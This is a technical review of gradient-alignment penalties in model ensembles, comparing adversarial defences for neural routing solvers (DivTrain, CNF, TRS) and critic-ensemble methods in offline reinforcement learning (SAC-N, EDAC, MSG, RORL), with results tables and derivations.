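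A problem with 100 locations has 200 coordinates. Two members' gradients have a cosine near 1 if their arrows point in similar directions at the locations where the arrows are longest. GAL penalises this agreement. Zhou and colleagues added GAL to the reinforcement loss with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.5, the value Kariyappa and Qureshi had chosen for images.

### The comparison with plain adversarial training

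Each ensemble in the main comparison started as three copies of one pretrained POMO solver and returned the shortest route its members found. The baseline used adversarial training, in which each member learned from instances altered to raise its own loss. DivTrain added the gradient-alignment penalty to this training. The third method, Zhou and colleagues' collaborative neural framework (CNF), trains the members together without penalising their gradients.

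The table gives average optimality gaps, in per cent, on 100-node TSP instances. The fixed attack computed its instances once, on the original POMO solver, while the current-model attack recomputed them on each ensemble's trained members.

| Ensemble of three | Unaltered instances | Fixed attack | Current-model attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.255 | 0.295 | 0.243 |
| DivTrain | 0.255 | 0.297 | 0.254 |
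| CNF | 0.118 | 0.236 | 0.217 |

**DivTrain did no better than plain adversarial training on any of the three measures.** The two ensembles' routes were equally long on unaltered instances. Under the current-model attack, DivTrain's were longer by 0.011% of the best route's length. Retraining the ensembles might well reverse differences this small, so they aren't evidence that the penalty did harm.

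Adversarial training itself helps. In one attacked instance from Zhou and colleagues, the original POMO's route is 12.48% longer than the best route, compared with 0.47% for CNF. All three defended ensembles in the table average below 0.3%, so a further defence has little left to improve.

TRS, which adds a smoothness penalty to the gradient-alignment one, had the lowest gap of these ensembles on unaltered instances (0.098%), but its gap on attacked instances was 0.528%, roughly twice DivTrain's. TRS may have given less protection against attacks because it flattens the loss only within a small radius of each training input, whereas the routing attack has no fixed radius.

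### Three copies of one solver

DivTrain and plain adversarial training gave such similar results that the penalty may barely have affected the members. This is quite plausible because they started from the same point.

When two members have identical weights and compute their losses on the same route, their input gradients are identical and the cosine is at its maximum of 1. Because this maximum is smooth, the cosine's derivative with respect to either member's weights is zero, so the penalty does not push the members apart. Something else has to separate them first, such as differences in the routes they sample.

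Even then, the penalty pushes the gradients apart only weakly at first. Widening the angle between two gradients from 1 degree to 2 lowers the cosine by about 0.0005, while widening it from 60 degrees to 61 lowers it by about 0.015. The push is therefore about 33 times as strong on gradients that already differ a lot as on nearly parallel ones. Kariyappa and Qureshi didn't start from copies of a trained model, so they wouldn't have faced this problem as much.

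The weight of 0.5 is also hard to justify without a test. With three members, the penalty can change the training loss by at most 0.75, and the strength of that incentive depends on the size of the other loss term. Kariyappa and Qureshi balanced the penalty against a classification loss. A reinforcement loss has a different scale, which varies with the routes the solver samples, so a weight that works for one loss could be far too small or too large for the other.

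A sweep over $\lambda$ and the cosine between members' gradients before and after training would have been simple to measure and helpful. Zhou and colleagues vary other settings in their sensitivity tests but not $\lambda$, and they report no cosines. If the cosines stayed near 1, we can learn little about diverse gradients from the experiment, because the ensemble never had them. If the cosines fell and the gaps stayed the same, that would be evidence against the penalty in this setting.

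Anyone wanting to check would probably have to reimplement the penalty, because the instructions in Zhou and colleagues' public code list training modes for CNF, plain adversarial training and the hardness-adaptive curriculum, but none for DivTrain or TRS.

### What the attack could detect

The current-model attack is white-box in that it uses the members' weights, but it doesn't target the ensemble's output. Zhou and colleagues attacked each member separately, pooled the resulting instances, and drew the test set from the pool.

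Suppose an attacked instance raises the first member's gap to 3% and leaves the other two at 0.2%. The ensemble returns one of the shorter routes, so its gap stays at 0.2% even though the attack worked on the first member. This would happen even in an ensemble with serious shared weaknesses, unless the perturbation aimed at one member also happened to raise the others' gaps.

The test should suit DivTrain particularly well, since an ensemble does better on it when an attack on one member leaves the others unaffected. DivTrain gained nothing here, which counts somewhat against the penalty. However, the plain ensemble's gap was 0.243% on these instances and 0.255% on unaltered ones, so the attack caused no visible damage on average for a better defence to prevent.

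An attack on a best-of-three ensemble has to raise the smallest of the three gaps. A single small perturbation can do this more easily when the members' gradients are aligned than when they are at right angles. Searching for such perturbations could therefore show a real difference between a diverse ensemble and a uniform one, but Zhou and colleagues' test couldn't measure that difference directly.

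Oddly, the fixed attack also did more damage to all three ensembles than the current-model attack did. In image classification, Athalye and colleagues treat a transfer attack that beats a white-box one as a warning sign. In routing, the explanation could be less worrying. The original POMO probably has a steeper loss than the defended solvers, and because the attack keeps the gradient's length, it would move the locations further when using POMO's gradients and create harder instances. But an attacker with full access could also have used those instances, so the current-model figures underestimate what a white-box attacker could do, even without a better method.

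The attack also took only one step. Repeated steps strengthen attacks on images, and they seem likely to matter at least as much in routing, where a small movement can change the solver's next stop and then the rest of the route.

The hardness-adaptive curriculum (HAC), a 2022 training method, alters random instances by one gradient step to make them harder for the current solver, and gives more weight to the harder ones. In *Generative Modeling for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning on the Traveling Salesman Problem*, Li, Bae and colleagues (2025) measured how much that step changes the locations' coordinates. On a map with sides of length 1, the average change to a coordinate was about 0.077, and the median was about 0.023. Most locations hardly moved, so the solver still trained on instances that looked close to random. The distances in Zhou and colleagues' test may be different, since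 they depend on the solver and step size.

Li and colleagues then looked for instances on which a HAC-trained solver failed. They built a test set called TSPLib50 by drawing 50 points at random from each of many real-world maps, which kept the arrangements realistic and the instances no larger than those the solver had trained on. The four worst cases all had clusters separated by wide empty spaces, and the solver often made elementary mistakes on them, including routes that crossed themselves. A low gap under a one-step attack is therefore weak evidence of how a solver will perform on the hardest arrangements it might be given.

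All of these gaps are also averages, so they can hide the worst instances, which are the ones that matter for worst-case robustness. An average gap of 0.25% could mean that every route is 0.25% too long, or that 99% of routes are optimal and the rest are 25% too long.

### How CNF makes the members cooperate

CNF tries to make the members good at different instances instead of giving them different gradients. A round of training works as follows:

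1. Attack each member separately, starting from ordinary instances.
2. Make a further set of attacked instances aimed at the whole ensemble. For each instance, find the member with the shortest route and move the locations to raise that member's loss. If the attack takes more steps, check again before each one which member is best.
3. Give the ordinary and attacked instances to a small extra network, the router, together with the length of each member's route. The router scores how useful each instance would be for training each member.
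4. Train every member on the instances with its highest scores. Each member receives the same number of instances, so none is left idle.
5. Reward the router if the ensemble's best routes have become shorter.

The second step targets the ensemble's actual output, the shortest route found by any member. At each iteration, it attacks whichever member currently has the shortest route. Run for many iterations, it would be a natural way to test any best-of-three ensemble, including one trained with DivTrain. With only one iteration, it cannot switch members, so it attacks only the member that was best on the original instance.

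In plain ensemble training, all three members may develop the same strengths and weaknesses if they learn from similar instances. The router addresses this because it can send an instance to the member that would benefit most from it. Its reward depends on the ensemble's result, so an instance that one member already solves well adds little to the reward, even if the other two solve it badly.

CNF had smaller gaps than plain adversarial training in all three columns, but most of its advantage was on ordinary instances, where its gap was 54% smaller. The gap was 20% smaller under the fixed attack and 11% smaller under the current-model attack.

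The training data could explain much of this pattern. The plain baseline trained only on its own adversarial instances, whereas CNF and HAC also trained on ordinary ones. Training on ordinary instances should improve performance on them with or without a router. The baseline's gap of 0.255% on ordinary instances was larger than the 0.14% that Kwon and colleagues reported for a single POMO solver, which suggests that the baseline had lost some of its original performance. A version of DivTrain that also trained on ordinary instances would have been a fairer comparison for CNF.

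Computation is another possible explanation. Zhou and colleagues report training times of 32, 85 and 94 hours for the methods they timed, so they added comparisons with equal training time and with larger models. They also compared CNF with adversarially trained ensembles of up to nine members.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of gradient diversity. CNF's members trained on different instances, so their gradients may well be less aligned than those of the plain ensemble's members, but we can't tell without measured cosines. CNF's success is therefore evidence for dividing the training instances among members, and it neither supports nor undermines the idea that members' gradients should point in different directions.

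### Later work changes the training instances

Research on robust solvers since CNF has focused on finding better training instances. A January 2026 study by Liu and colleagues shares an author with CNF and cites it as the ensemble approach to defence. The study's own defence is for single solvers and uses no gradient-alignment penalty.

The solver handles problems with several objectives, such as two different costs for the same journey, so there is no single best route, only a set of trade-offs in which lowering one cost raises another. It takes a preference, which is a set of weights for how much each objective matters, and produces a route to suit it. Liu and colleagues score the whole set of routes by its hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that at least one of the routes beats. Their gap is the percentage by which a neural solver's hypervolume falls short of a classical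 method's.

For each preference separately, their attack takes three steps along the gradient of the same kind of reinforcement loss that CNF uses. It produced a gap of 4.32% in one solver on 100-node CVRP with two objectives, and a gap of 7.09% in another on the knapsack problem, which involves choosing which items to pack within a weight limit.

More attack steps did not reliably make the attack stronger. When Liu and colleagues varied the number from one to ten, the gap was largest at three steps and had a second peak at eight. A search for the worst instance shouldn't get weaker with more steps, since it could keep the worst instance found so far. But the attack raises a loss on sampled routes, while the gap measures the quality of the final set of routes, so a higher loss may not produce a larger gap.

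To defend the solvers, Liu and colleagues generated a pool of hard instances from the original solver and mixed them with new ordinary ones during further training. For each batch, they also tried several nearby preferences and trained on the one where the solver currently did worst. They tested four solvers, with and without this defence, on instances unlike the ordinary training ones, such as maps with clustered locations. The defence lowered the gap of all four. On 100-node instances, for example, the gap of a solver called PMOCO fell from 1.40% to 0.06% on TSP with two objectives, and from 3.07% to 0.96% with three. On CVRP it fell from 2.75% to −0.31%, so the solver slightly outperformed the classical method.

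These are large improvements on unfamiliar maps. But Liu and colleagues tested the defended solvers on fixed sets of clustered, ordinary and benchmark instances and did not attack them again. The image defences also looked best on fixed tests like these. The pool of hard instances exploited the original solver's weaknesses, and the defended solvers may have different ones.

To address HAC's failures, Li and colleagues changed the source of the training instances. They trained a variational autoencoder, a type of generative model, on artificial maps containing clusters of different sizes, then used it to produce new maps, including some that mixed tight clusters with scattered locations. A gradient step made these maps harder, and the solver trained on the result. Because the starting maps are more varied, the solver can train on distant clusters that the gradient step has too short a reach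 to create. Li and colleagues report that most of the improvement came in the worst cases.

A generator can also learn to look for hard instances directly. *Learning to Generate Hard Instances* (Jiang, Wu and Zhang), a preprint that predates CNF, alternates between improving a network that produces instances and another that estimates how hard they are. This method doesn't depend on the solver's input gradient, so it could find weaknesses that a one-step gradient attack misses.

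*DCL-GPGLS* (2026) also adapts training to instance difficulty, but it uses genetic programming, which evolves a population of routing rules, instead of neural solvers. After each generation, it measures which instances the current rules handle badly and changes how often each instance appears in training. As in CNF, an instance's difficulty depends on the current solvers, but DCL-GPGLS uses it to set how often they all train on the instance, while CNF uses it to choose which solver trains on it.

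## Why did offline reinforcement learning adopt a nearly identical penalty?

In image classification and routing, researchers used the gradient-alignment penalty to defend against inputs deliberately altered to make a model fail. Offline reinforcement learning has a similar problem even without an attacker, because training pushes the system toward actions whose value it overestimates.

### How a policy exploits its critic

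Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed set of records and never lets it try anything out. This suits tasks such as driving or medical treatment, where trial and error could do serious harm. Each record contains a state $s$, the action $a$ taken there, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. A critic $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Training moves the estimate toward the target

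$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'),$$

where $a'$ is the action the policy would choose in $s'$, and $\gamma$, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At the same time, training adjusts the policy to choose actions that the critic rates highly.

The action $a'$ may not appear in the records. Suppose a robot's records contain only gentle movements, and the critic overrates a violent one. The policy shifts toward the violent movement, and the inflated estimate spreads to earlier states through their targets. The robot would correct the estimate if it could try the movement and fall over, but training uses only the fixed records.

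In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) measured the damage on D4RL, a benchmark of records from simulated robots. Its scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert one. They trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for learning by trial and error, on records of a mediocre policy controlling a one-legged hopping robot. SAC scored 0.8, while imitating the recorded actions scored 54.1.

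### Taking the lowest estimate

SAC uses the lower of two critics' estimates. An and colleagues increased the number of critics to $N$ and called the result SAC-N. It uses the lowest estimate both to compute the critics' shared target and to update the policy.

The critics start from different random weights. On recorded actions, they learn from the same targets and come to agree. On other actions they have no common data to follow, so their estimates differ more, and the lowest one falls further below the average. If the estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected minimum is approximately

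$$m - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N-\pi/8}{N-\pi/4+1}\right)\sigma,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The multiplier on $\sigma$ is 0.60 for two critics, 1.56 for ten, 2.25 for 50 and 3.03 for 500. It grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log N}$, as *UNIQ* (2026) notes, so going from 50 critics to 500 strengthens the deduction by only about a third. And if the critics happen to agree on an unseen action, $\sigma$ is zero and extra critics don't help at all.

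SAC-N needed 500 critics on the hopping robot's mediocre records. An and colleagues investigated why and found that the policy did worse when the critics' input gradients were more closely aligned. The input here is the action, so the gradient $\nabla_a Q_j$ shows how critic $j$'s estimate changes as the action changes.

### From aligned gradients to a penalty

An and colleagues start at a recorded action $a$ and assume that all the critics agree there. They also assume that each critic is linear nearby, and scale its gradient $q_j$ to length 1. If the policy moves a distance $k$ in direction $w$, critic $j$'s estimate changes by $k\,(w \cdot q_j)$. The variance of the estimates at the new action is then

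$$\mathrm{Var}\big(Q_j(s, a+kw)\big) = k^2\, w^\top V w,$$

where $V$ is the covariance matrix of the gradients. The smallest eigenvalue of $V$, $\lambda_{\min}$, gives the variance in the direction where the critics disagree least. If $\lambda_{\min}$ is close to zero, the policy can move in that direction without any warning from the critics.

An and colleagues next show that aligned gradients make $\lambda_{\min}$ small. Let $\bar q$ be the average gradient. The eigenvalues of $V$ add up to its total variance, which equals $1-\|\bar q\|^2$. If every pair of gradients has a cosine of at least $1-\epsilon$, the total variance is at most $\epsilon(N-1)/N$. The smallest of $d$ eigenvalues cannot exceed their average, so for actions with $d$ dimensions,

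$$\mathrm{Var}\big(Q_j(s, a+kw_{\min})\big) \le \frac{1}{d}\,\frac{N-1}{N}\,k^2\epsilon.$$

With ten critics, three action dimensions and cosines of at least 0.9, this variance is at most $0.03k^2$, so the standard deviation is at most $0.17k$. By contrast, a single critic's estimate could change by as much as $k$ over the same distance.

The obvious remedy would be to maximise $\lambda_{\min}$ itself. But the usual ways of computing an eigenvalue are iterative, and training through every iteration is expensive. An and colleagues therefore maximised the total variance, which means making the average gradient as short as possible. Expanding its squared length gives

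$$N^2\|\bar q\|^2 = N + \sum_{i\neq j} q_i\cdot q_j,$$

so shortening the average gradient is the same as lowering the sum of the pairwise cosines. Their penalty is this sum divided by $N-1$ and multiplied by a weight $\eta$. They added it to the critics' ordinary loss and called the method Ensemble-Diversified Actor-Critic (EDAC).

EDAC and GAL both penalise pairwise cosines, but EDAC uses a plain sum, so every pair has equal weight. The sum also takes little compute. Fifty critics form 1,225 pairs, but EDAC only needs to add up the 50 gradients and measure the length of the result, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of critics, $N$.

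### A worked example with two critics

Suppose an action has two components and both critics value the recorded action at 10. The first critic's gradient is (1, 0). The table shows what happens when the policy moves the action a distance of 1, for three possible gradients of the second critic.

| Second critic's gradient | Cosine | Total variance | Lowest estimate after following the first critic's gradient | Highest possible lowest estimate |
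|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 10.8 | 10.95 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 10.71 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |

In the first row, moving the policy along the sum of the two gradients raises both critics' estimates to 10.95. The estimates match perfectly, but the records may contain no evidence for this improvement. When the gradients are at right angles, the estimates still match along the sum, but the apparent improvement falls to 0.71. When the gradients are opposite, no small change raises both estimates.

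The last column follows the formula for a shared attack on an image ensemble, since the policy also needs one change that works on every member. The lowest estimate can rise by at most $k\|\bar q\|$, which suggests a more direct reason for shortening the average gradient than the eigenvalue argument.

Maximising the total variance does not guarantee equal eigenvalues, although An and colleagues reason that it does by spreading the gradients evenly over all directions. The total variance is also at its maximum when half the gradients point one way and half the opposite way, and then the critics agree completely in every perpendicular direction. Small ensembles are also limited because $N$ gradients can vary in at most $N-1$ directions. An and colleagues used 20 critics for a pen-turning task with a simulated hand that has 24 degrees of freedom, so under the linear approximation there were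 at least five directions without any disagreement. If the average gradient is zero, the critics predict no improvement in those directions, but they also give no sign of uncertainty there.

The penalty can also make the policy less likely to improve on the recorded behaviour. When a nearby action is better than the recorded one, good critics should have similar gradients, but the penalty pushes those gradients apart.

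### What the penalty gained

An and colleagues trained policies on 18 D4RL datasets, six for each of three simulated robots. EDAC averaged 85.2, SAC-N 84.5, and conservative Q-learning (CQL), the strongest earlier method in their comparison, 73.7. Most of the improvement over CQL therefore came from using many critics and taking the lowest estimate. EDAC scored higher than SAC-N on ten datasets and lower on eight. Its selected penalty weight was zero on two datasets.

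The penalty's main benefit is a smaller ensemble. On the hopper tasks, SAC-N needed 200 to 500 critics, while EDAC needed fewer than 50. On the halfcheetah, a two-legged runner, both methods used ten. The most direct evidence comes from a hopper test in which An and colleagues kept 50 critics and varied only the penalty weight $\eta$.

| Source of the hopper records | $\eta=0$ | $\eta=0.5$ | $\eta=1$ | $\eta=2$ | $\eta=5$ |
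|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 25.3 | 9.3 | 6.7 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Mediocre policy | 7.3 | 102.2 | 101.6 | 94.5 | 75.5 |
| Expert policy | 2.3 | 110.3 | 110.1 | 109.8 | 109.9 |
| Mediocre and expert policies | 46.9 | 103.8 | 110.7 | 109.8 | 109.8 |
| Training history up to mediocre level | 100.9 | 100.3 | 101.0 | 100.2 | 20.6 |
| Full training history | 105.6 | 104.9 | 105.4 | 104.0 | 106.3 |

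On three of the datasets, the penalty raised a failing or unreliable policy to about expert level. Those datasets come from one or two fixed policies, so they probably cover a narrow range of actions. On training histories, which contain the attempts of many successive policies, 50 critics were enough without the penalty. On random data, which a good policy has to depart from, every positive penalty weight lowered the score.

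Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain effects this large. They show that the penalty can replace additional critics, since SAC-N reached 100.3 on the mediocre records with 500 critics. The hand tasks provide some evidence that the penalty does more than replace critics. On 5,000 recorded steps of people turning a pen, EDAC scored 52.1 with 20 critics. SAC-N's best score was 9.5, with 100 critics, although An and colleagues tried up to 200.

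EDAC reduces computation by less than it reduces the number of critics. On the hopper task, a thousand training updates took 44.1 seconds with SAC-N's 500 critics and 30.8 seconds with EDAC, and memory use fell from 5.1 to 1.8 gigabytes. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues found in *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (2022) that EDAC also needed more updates, so it took about as long as SAC-N to reach its final score.

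When the number of critics stays the same, the penalty only adds computation. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, timed a million updates on one of the halfcheetah datasets. EDAC took 127 minutes and SAC-N 108 in one software library, 113 and 99 in another, and 20.8 and 7.7 in their own, much faster implementation.

### Why diversify gradients instead of estimates?

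An and colleagues tried a simpler method, rewarding differences between the critics' estimates, on expert records of a walking robot. The policy failed at every weight they tested. At the highest weight, the estimates had a standard deviation of 10.6 on recorded actions and 15.1 on random ones, compared with 1.2 and 10.5 for EDAC. The gradient penalty lets the critics' estimates stay close on a recorded action but differ as the policy moves away from it, so using the lowest estimate penalizes unfamiliar actions much more selectively.

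How well the penalty works also depends on the rule that combines the critics. An and colleagues added the penalty to CQL, which directly lowers value estimates for actions outside the data. With the best penalty weight, the score on the hopper's mediocre records rose from 61.9 to 69.2, well short of EDAC's 101.6.

### How the purpose differs from the image defence

An and colleagues reached the penalty by asking when value estimates vary too little. They do not cite Kariyappa and Qureshi's paper and may have developed the penalty independently.

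In robotics, the closest counterpart to DivTrain's images would be the robot's observations. EDAC instead takes gradients with respect to the action, so its derivation gives no reason to expect protection against tampering with the robot's sensors.

In offline reinforcement learning, the critics must withstand the policy's own optimisation, which is in some ways a demanding test. The optimisation has full access to every critic and directly targets their combined output, the lowest estimate. It runs for up to three million updates, and no small perturbation limit keeps it near the recorded actions. But it only moves the policy towards actions with high estimates and is not designed to evade the defence, so it poses no threat wherever the estimates are low enough.

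The two kinds of ensemble also use disagreement differently. A voting classifier needs most of its members to stay correct, whereas in EDAC one critic's low estimate is enough to steer the policy away from an unseen action, even if none of the critics is accurate. If the low estimate is wrong, the policy may miss a good action, but it can usually choose one close to those in the dataset instead. An image classifier has no similarly safe option unless its designers allow it to abstain.

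### Do the critics need separate targets?

In both SAC-N and EDAC, every critic learns from the same target, computed from the lowest estimate. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) argue in *Why So Pessimistic?* that sharing a target is a mistake, and they name An and colleagues' work as an example. Their analysis replaces the minimum with the average estimate minus one standard deviation.

When a critic learns from its own estimates of later states, random errors in those estimates feed back into earlier ones. For very wide networks, Ghasemipour and colleagues describe this feedback with a matrix $B$, whose entries can be negative. Let $u_i$ be the random errors that come from critic $i$'s starting weights. The deductions from the average estimate are

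$$\text{separate targets: } \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(Bu_i)^2\big]}, \qquad \text{shared target: } B\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[u_i^2\big]}.$$

With separate targets, each critic's errors propagate through its own feedback before the spread between critics is calculated, so the result can't be negative. With a shared target, the spread is calculated at each state first and then multiplied by $B$, whose negative entries can turn the penalty into a bonus.

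Suppose an estimate depends on two errors with weights of 1 and −0.5 and standard deviations of 0.2 and 1. A shared target gives a deduction of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the estimate that was meant to be cautious is 0.3 above the average. If the errors are independent, separate targets give a deduction of about 0.54.

Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with small random datasets and linear critics, and excluded those in which the estimates might grow without limit. In 221 runs, the shared target produced a bonus for at least one action. This shows the problem can occur easily, but the simulations used artificial data and no gradient penalty.

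Their own method, Model Standard-deviation Gradients (MSG), gives each critic a separate target and trains the policy on the critics' average estimate minus a multiple of their standard deviation. MSG sets the multiple directly, to 4 or 8 in most tests. Reaching a multiple of 4 by taking the lowest estimate would require about 19,000 critics, according to the formula above.

The largest difference appeared in a maze task, where a four-legged robot must combine parts of different recorded journeys to reach a goal. On the two datasets for the largest maze, MSG with 64 critics scored 72.6 and 71.4, against 39.6 and 47.5 for the best earlier method. Versions with a shared target failed completely on the medium and large mazes with either 4 or 64 critics, although their code differed from MSG's by only two lines.

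The evidence from the simpler locomotion tasks is less clear. Ghasemipour and colleagues report in their main text that with four critics, training on the shared lowest estimate matched MSG, but with 64 it did much worse on seven of 12 datasets. An appendix describes the same version as far behind MSG. An and colleagues, however, got near-expert scores on the hopper using hundreds of critics with a shared target. The reason for the conflict is uncertain, because the two groups used different code and Ghasemipour and colleagues also tuned a CQL-style term that lowers estimates for the policy's actions.

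Separate targets and the gradient penalty both preserve disagreement between critics. Separate targets let each critic's random starting point keep influencing its later estimates, while the penalty pushes the critics apart at each recorded action. Combining them would show whether the penalty adds anything once the targets are separate. Ghasemipour and colleagues' comparisons of target types don't answer this because none included the penalty.

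### Other ways to need fewer critics

Nikulin and colleagues matched EDAC without a diversity penalty by raising the batch size from 256 to 10,000 and adjusting the learning rate, leaving the rest of SAC-N largely unchanged. Their method averaged 93.4 over nine datasets, the same as EDAC, and trained several times faster than the earlier ensembles. They found that disagreement about random actions keeps growing for a long time during training, and that larger batches bring it to the same level sooner.

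The hopper's mediocre records were again the exception. Larger updates with 50 critics weren't enough, but adding layer normalization, which rescales the values inside each critic, produced strong results with only 25 critics. Layer normalization also lowered the score on one of the easier datasets by almost ten points because it made the policy too cautious.

### Later methods that reuse the penalty

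Zheng (2025), in *SALE-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Q-Networks*, added EDAC's penalty to TD7, an algorithm that gives its critics extra learned features of states and actions. The resulting method, EDTD7, uses ten critics on every dataset and also rewards the policy for staying close to recorded actions. Zheng tried penalty weights of 0, 1 and 5 and reports that 1 was stable and performed best, but shows the results only as learning curves. In another test, removing the ensemble and the penalty together lowered performance considerably, but this doesn't show how much each contributed.

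EDTD7 looks much better than EDAC in Zheng's main comparison, partly because Zheng trained EDAC for one million updates instead of the three million its developers used. On expert halfcheetah records, Zheng's EDAC scored 3.4, compared with 106.8 in the original paper. Across 15 datasets, EDTD7 averages 80.7, while EDAC's published scores average 82.9. EDTD7 comes close with a third of the updates and, on the hopper, a fifth of the critics, but how much the penalty contributes to this is unknown.

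*Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions and Clinically Aligned Rewards* (2025) draws on EDAC's critic ensemble and diversity loss, among other methods, for ventilator control. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents EDAC as the standard solution to SAC-N's need for large ensembles. However, *UNIQ* reports that ReBRAC, a carefully tuned method with only two critics, can match or exceed EDAC.

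Tuning makes all these comparisons less certain. An and colleagues chose EDAC's penalty weight separately for different datasets, from 0 to 5 for the locomotion tasks and from 10 to 1,000 for the hand tasks. A poor choice can greatly reduce performance; a weight of 5 lowered one hopper score from about 100 to 20.6. Someone with only recorded data may have no safe way to find the right weight, since comparing policies normally means running them.

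Jackson and colleagues therefore compared ten algorithms while limiting the number of trial runs for choosing settings. No algorithm did well on all nine datasets. ReBRAC and implicit Q-learning were the strongest overall. Implicit Q-learning avoids estimating the value of unseen actions.

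## Do diverse critics and reward models hold up under attack or heavy optimisation?

EDAC earned its D4RL scores in a simulator that showed the policy the robot's true state, after training on records that nobody had tampered with. Two studies removed these conditions one at a time. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *RORL*, falsified what a trained policy observes, and Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, spoiled the records before training. (Rui Yang is the first author of both, and a different person from the first authors of *TRS* and *DVERGE*.)

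### False readings

A simulated robot's state is a list of readings, such as joint angles and speeds. The attacker alters the readings on their way to the policy but leaves the robot itself alone. Yang, Bai and colleagues rescaled each reading to a standard deviation of 1, so a perturbation limit of 0.1 lets the attacker shift every reading by a tenth of its usual spread. They tested limits from 0 to 0.3 and chose the false state $\hat s$ in three ways:

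- Random noise picks any point within the limit.
- The action-difference attack looks for the false state that changes the policy's choice of action most.
- The minimum-value attack looks for the false state that leads to the worst action, as judged by the critics' average estimate $\bar Q$ in the true state $s$:

$$\min_{\|\hat s - s\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \bar Q\big(s, \pi(\hat s)\big).$$

The second and third attacks each had a weak version, which took the best of 50 random points, and a strong version, which took ten gradient steps from each of 20 starting points.

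Yang, Bai and colleagues attacked three ensembles of ten critics each, all trained on records of a mediocre policy. SAC-10 is the plain ensemble, which uses its critics' lowest estimate. EDAC adds the gradient-alignment penalty with a weight of 1. RORL, their own method, adds smoothing and extra pessimism. The table gives scores averaged over all perturbation limits, and the two targeted attacks are the strong versions. The unattacked scores come from separate benchmark runs, in which RORL trained with smaller perturbations.

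| Robot and ensemble | No attack | Random noise | Action difference | Minimum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, SAC-10 | 64.9 | 60.1 | 34.2 | 25.7 |
| Halfcheetah, EDAC | 64.1 | 59.2 | 33.0 | 25.0 |
| Halfcheetah, RORL | 66.8 | 58.6 | 38.0 | 28.2 |
| Walker, SAC-10 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 23.0 | 18.5 |
| Walker, EDAC | 87.6 | 95.1 | 37.2 | 35.9 |
| Walker, RORL | 102.4 | 94.1 | 56.9 | 43.3 |
| Hopper, SAC-10 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
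| Hopper, EDAC | 103.6 | 72.2 | 45.5 | 23.7 |
| Hopper, RORL | 104.8 | 84.8 | 53.9 | 34.7 |

EDAC's average of 23.7 on the hopper matches that of a policy that keeps its full score up to a perturbation of about 0.07 and scores nothing beyond that. Yang, Bai and colleagues also computed an average that gives larger perturbations more weight. On this measure, EDAC's hopper score under the strong minimum-value attack drops to 9.6 and RORL's to 21.1. On the walker, EDAC's weighted score is 18.8 and RORL's is 26.7. RORL degrades more slowly than EDAC, but the attack still harms it considerably.

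SAC-10 and EDAC had the same number of critics and nearly the same settings, but only EDAC used the gradient penalty, so comparing them nearly isolates the penalty's effect under attack. The comparison is cleanest on halfcheetah, where both ensembles learned to run equally well. **The penalty did not help there.** SAC-10 scored 0.7 to 1.7 points higher under each of the five attacks, which is too small a difference to suggest that the penalty did harm.

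The results for the other two robots are less informative. SAC-10 never learned to hop, so its hopper policy had no performance to lose. On the walker, EDAC scored about twice as much as SAC-10 under the strongest attack. But SAC-10's unattacked score had a standard deviation of 45.3 over four runs, which suggests that some of its policies walked well and others fell over. Both ensembles kept about 38% of the score they had under random noise, so EDAC's advantage seems to come from learning to walk more reliably rather than from losing less when attacked.

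This is unsurprising because the penalty acts on gradients with respect to the action, while these attacks change the state. Results from one penalty weight on one robot are still weak evidence, and whether the penalty protects critics in general remains untested.

EDAC's results may also be too favourable. The minimum-value attack uses the target's own critics to find bad actions, so uneven critics can misdirect it. Yang, Bai and colleagues therefore swapped the critics, using RORL's to attack EDAC and EDAC's to attack RORL. When the attacker used the same critics against both policies, RORL's lead on the walker at the largest limit grew from 37.3 points to 51.2. Part of EDAC's apparent robustness therefore came from misleading the attack, as happens with gradient masking in image classifiers. All the attacks also choose each false state without planning ahead, so an attacker that planned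 several steps ahead could presumably do more damage.

### Smoothing or pessimism?

RORL adds three terms to SAC-10. The first smooths the policy, penalising the largest change in its action distribution that a small change of state can cause. The second smooths each critic $Q_i$. If $\delta = Q_i(\hat s, a) - Q_i(s, a)$ is the change in its estimate between a recorded state and a nearby one, the penalty is

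$$0.8\,\max(\delta, 0)^2 + 0.2\,\min(\delta, 0)^2$$

at the nearby state where this quantity is largest. A rise in the estimate costs four times as much as an equal fall, because offline training is more easily misled by inflated values.

Smoothing has an awkward side effect. If neighbouring states must have similar values, a high value can spread from a recorded state to an unrecorded one that is actually dangerous. The third term is there to prevent this. It samples a state $\hat s$ near a recorded one, lets the policy choose an action $\hat a$ there, and trains each critic toward the lower target

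$$Q_i(\hat s, \hat a) - \lambda\, u(\hat s, \hat a),$$

where $u$ is the standard deviation of the critics' estimates and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pessimism. The term makes direct use of disagreement between the critics, without pushing their gradients apart.

Yang, Bai and colleagues removed the terms one at a time on the walker.

| Version of RORL | Average over five attacks | Strong minimum-value attack |
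|---|---|---|
| Complete | 71.2 | 43.3 |
| No critic smoothing | 68.7 | 40.2 |
| No policy smoothing | 65.3 | 39.3 |
| Pessimism at recorded states only | 52.4 | 26.9 |
| No added pessimism | 45.2 | 22.0 |

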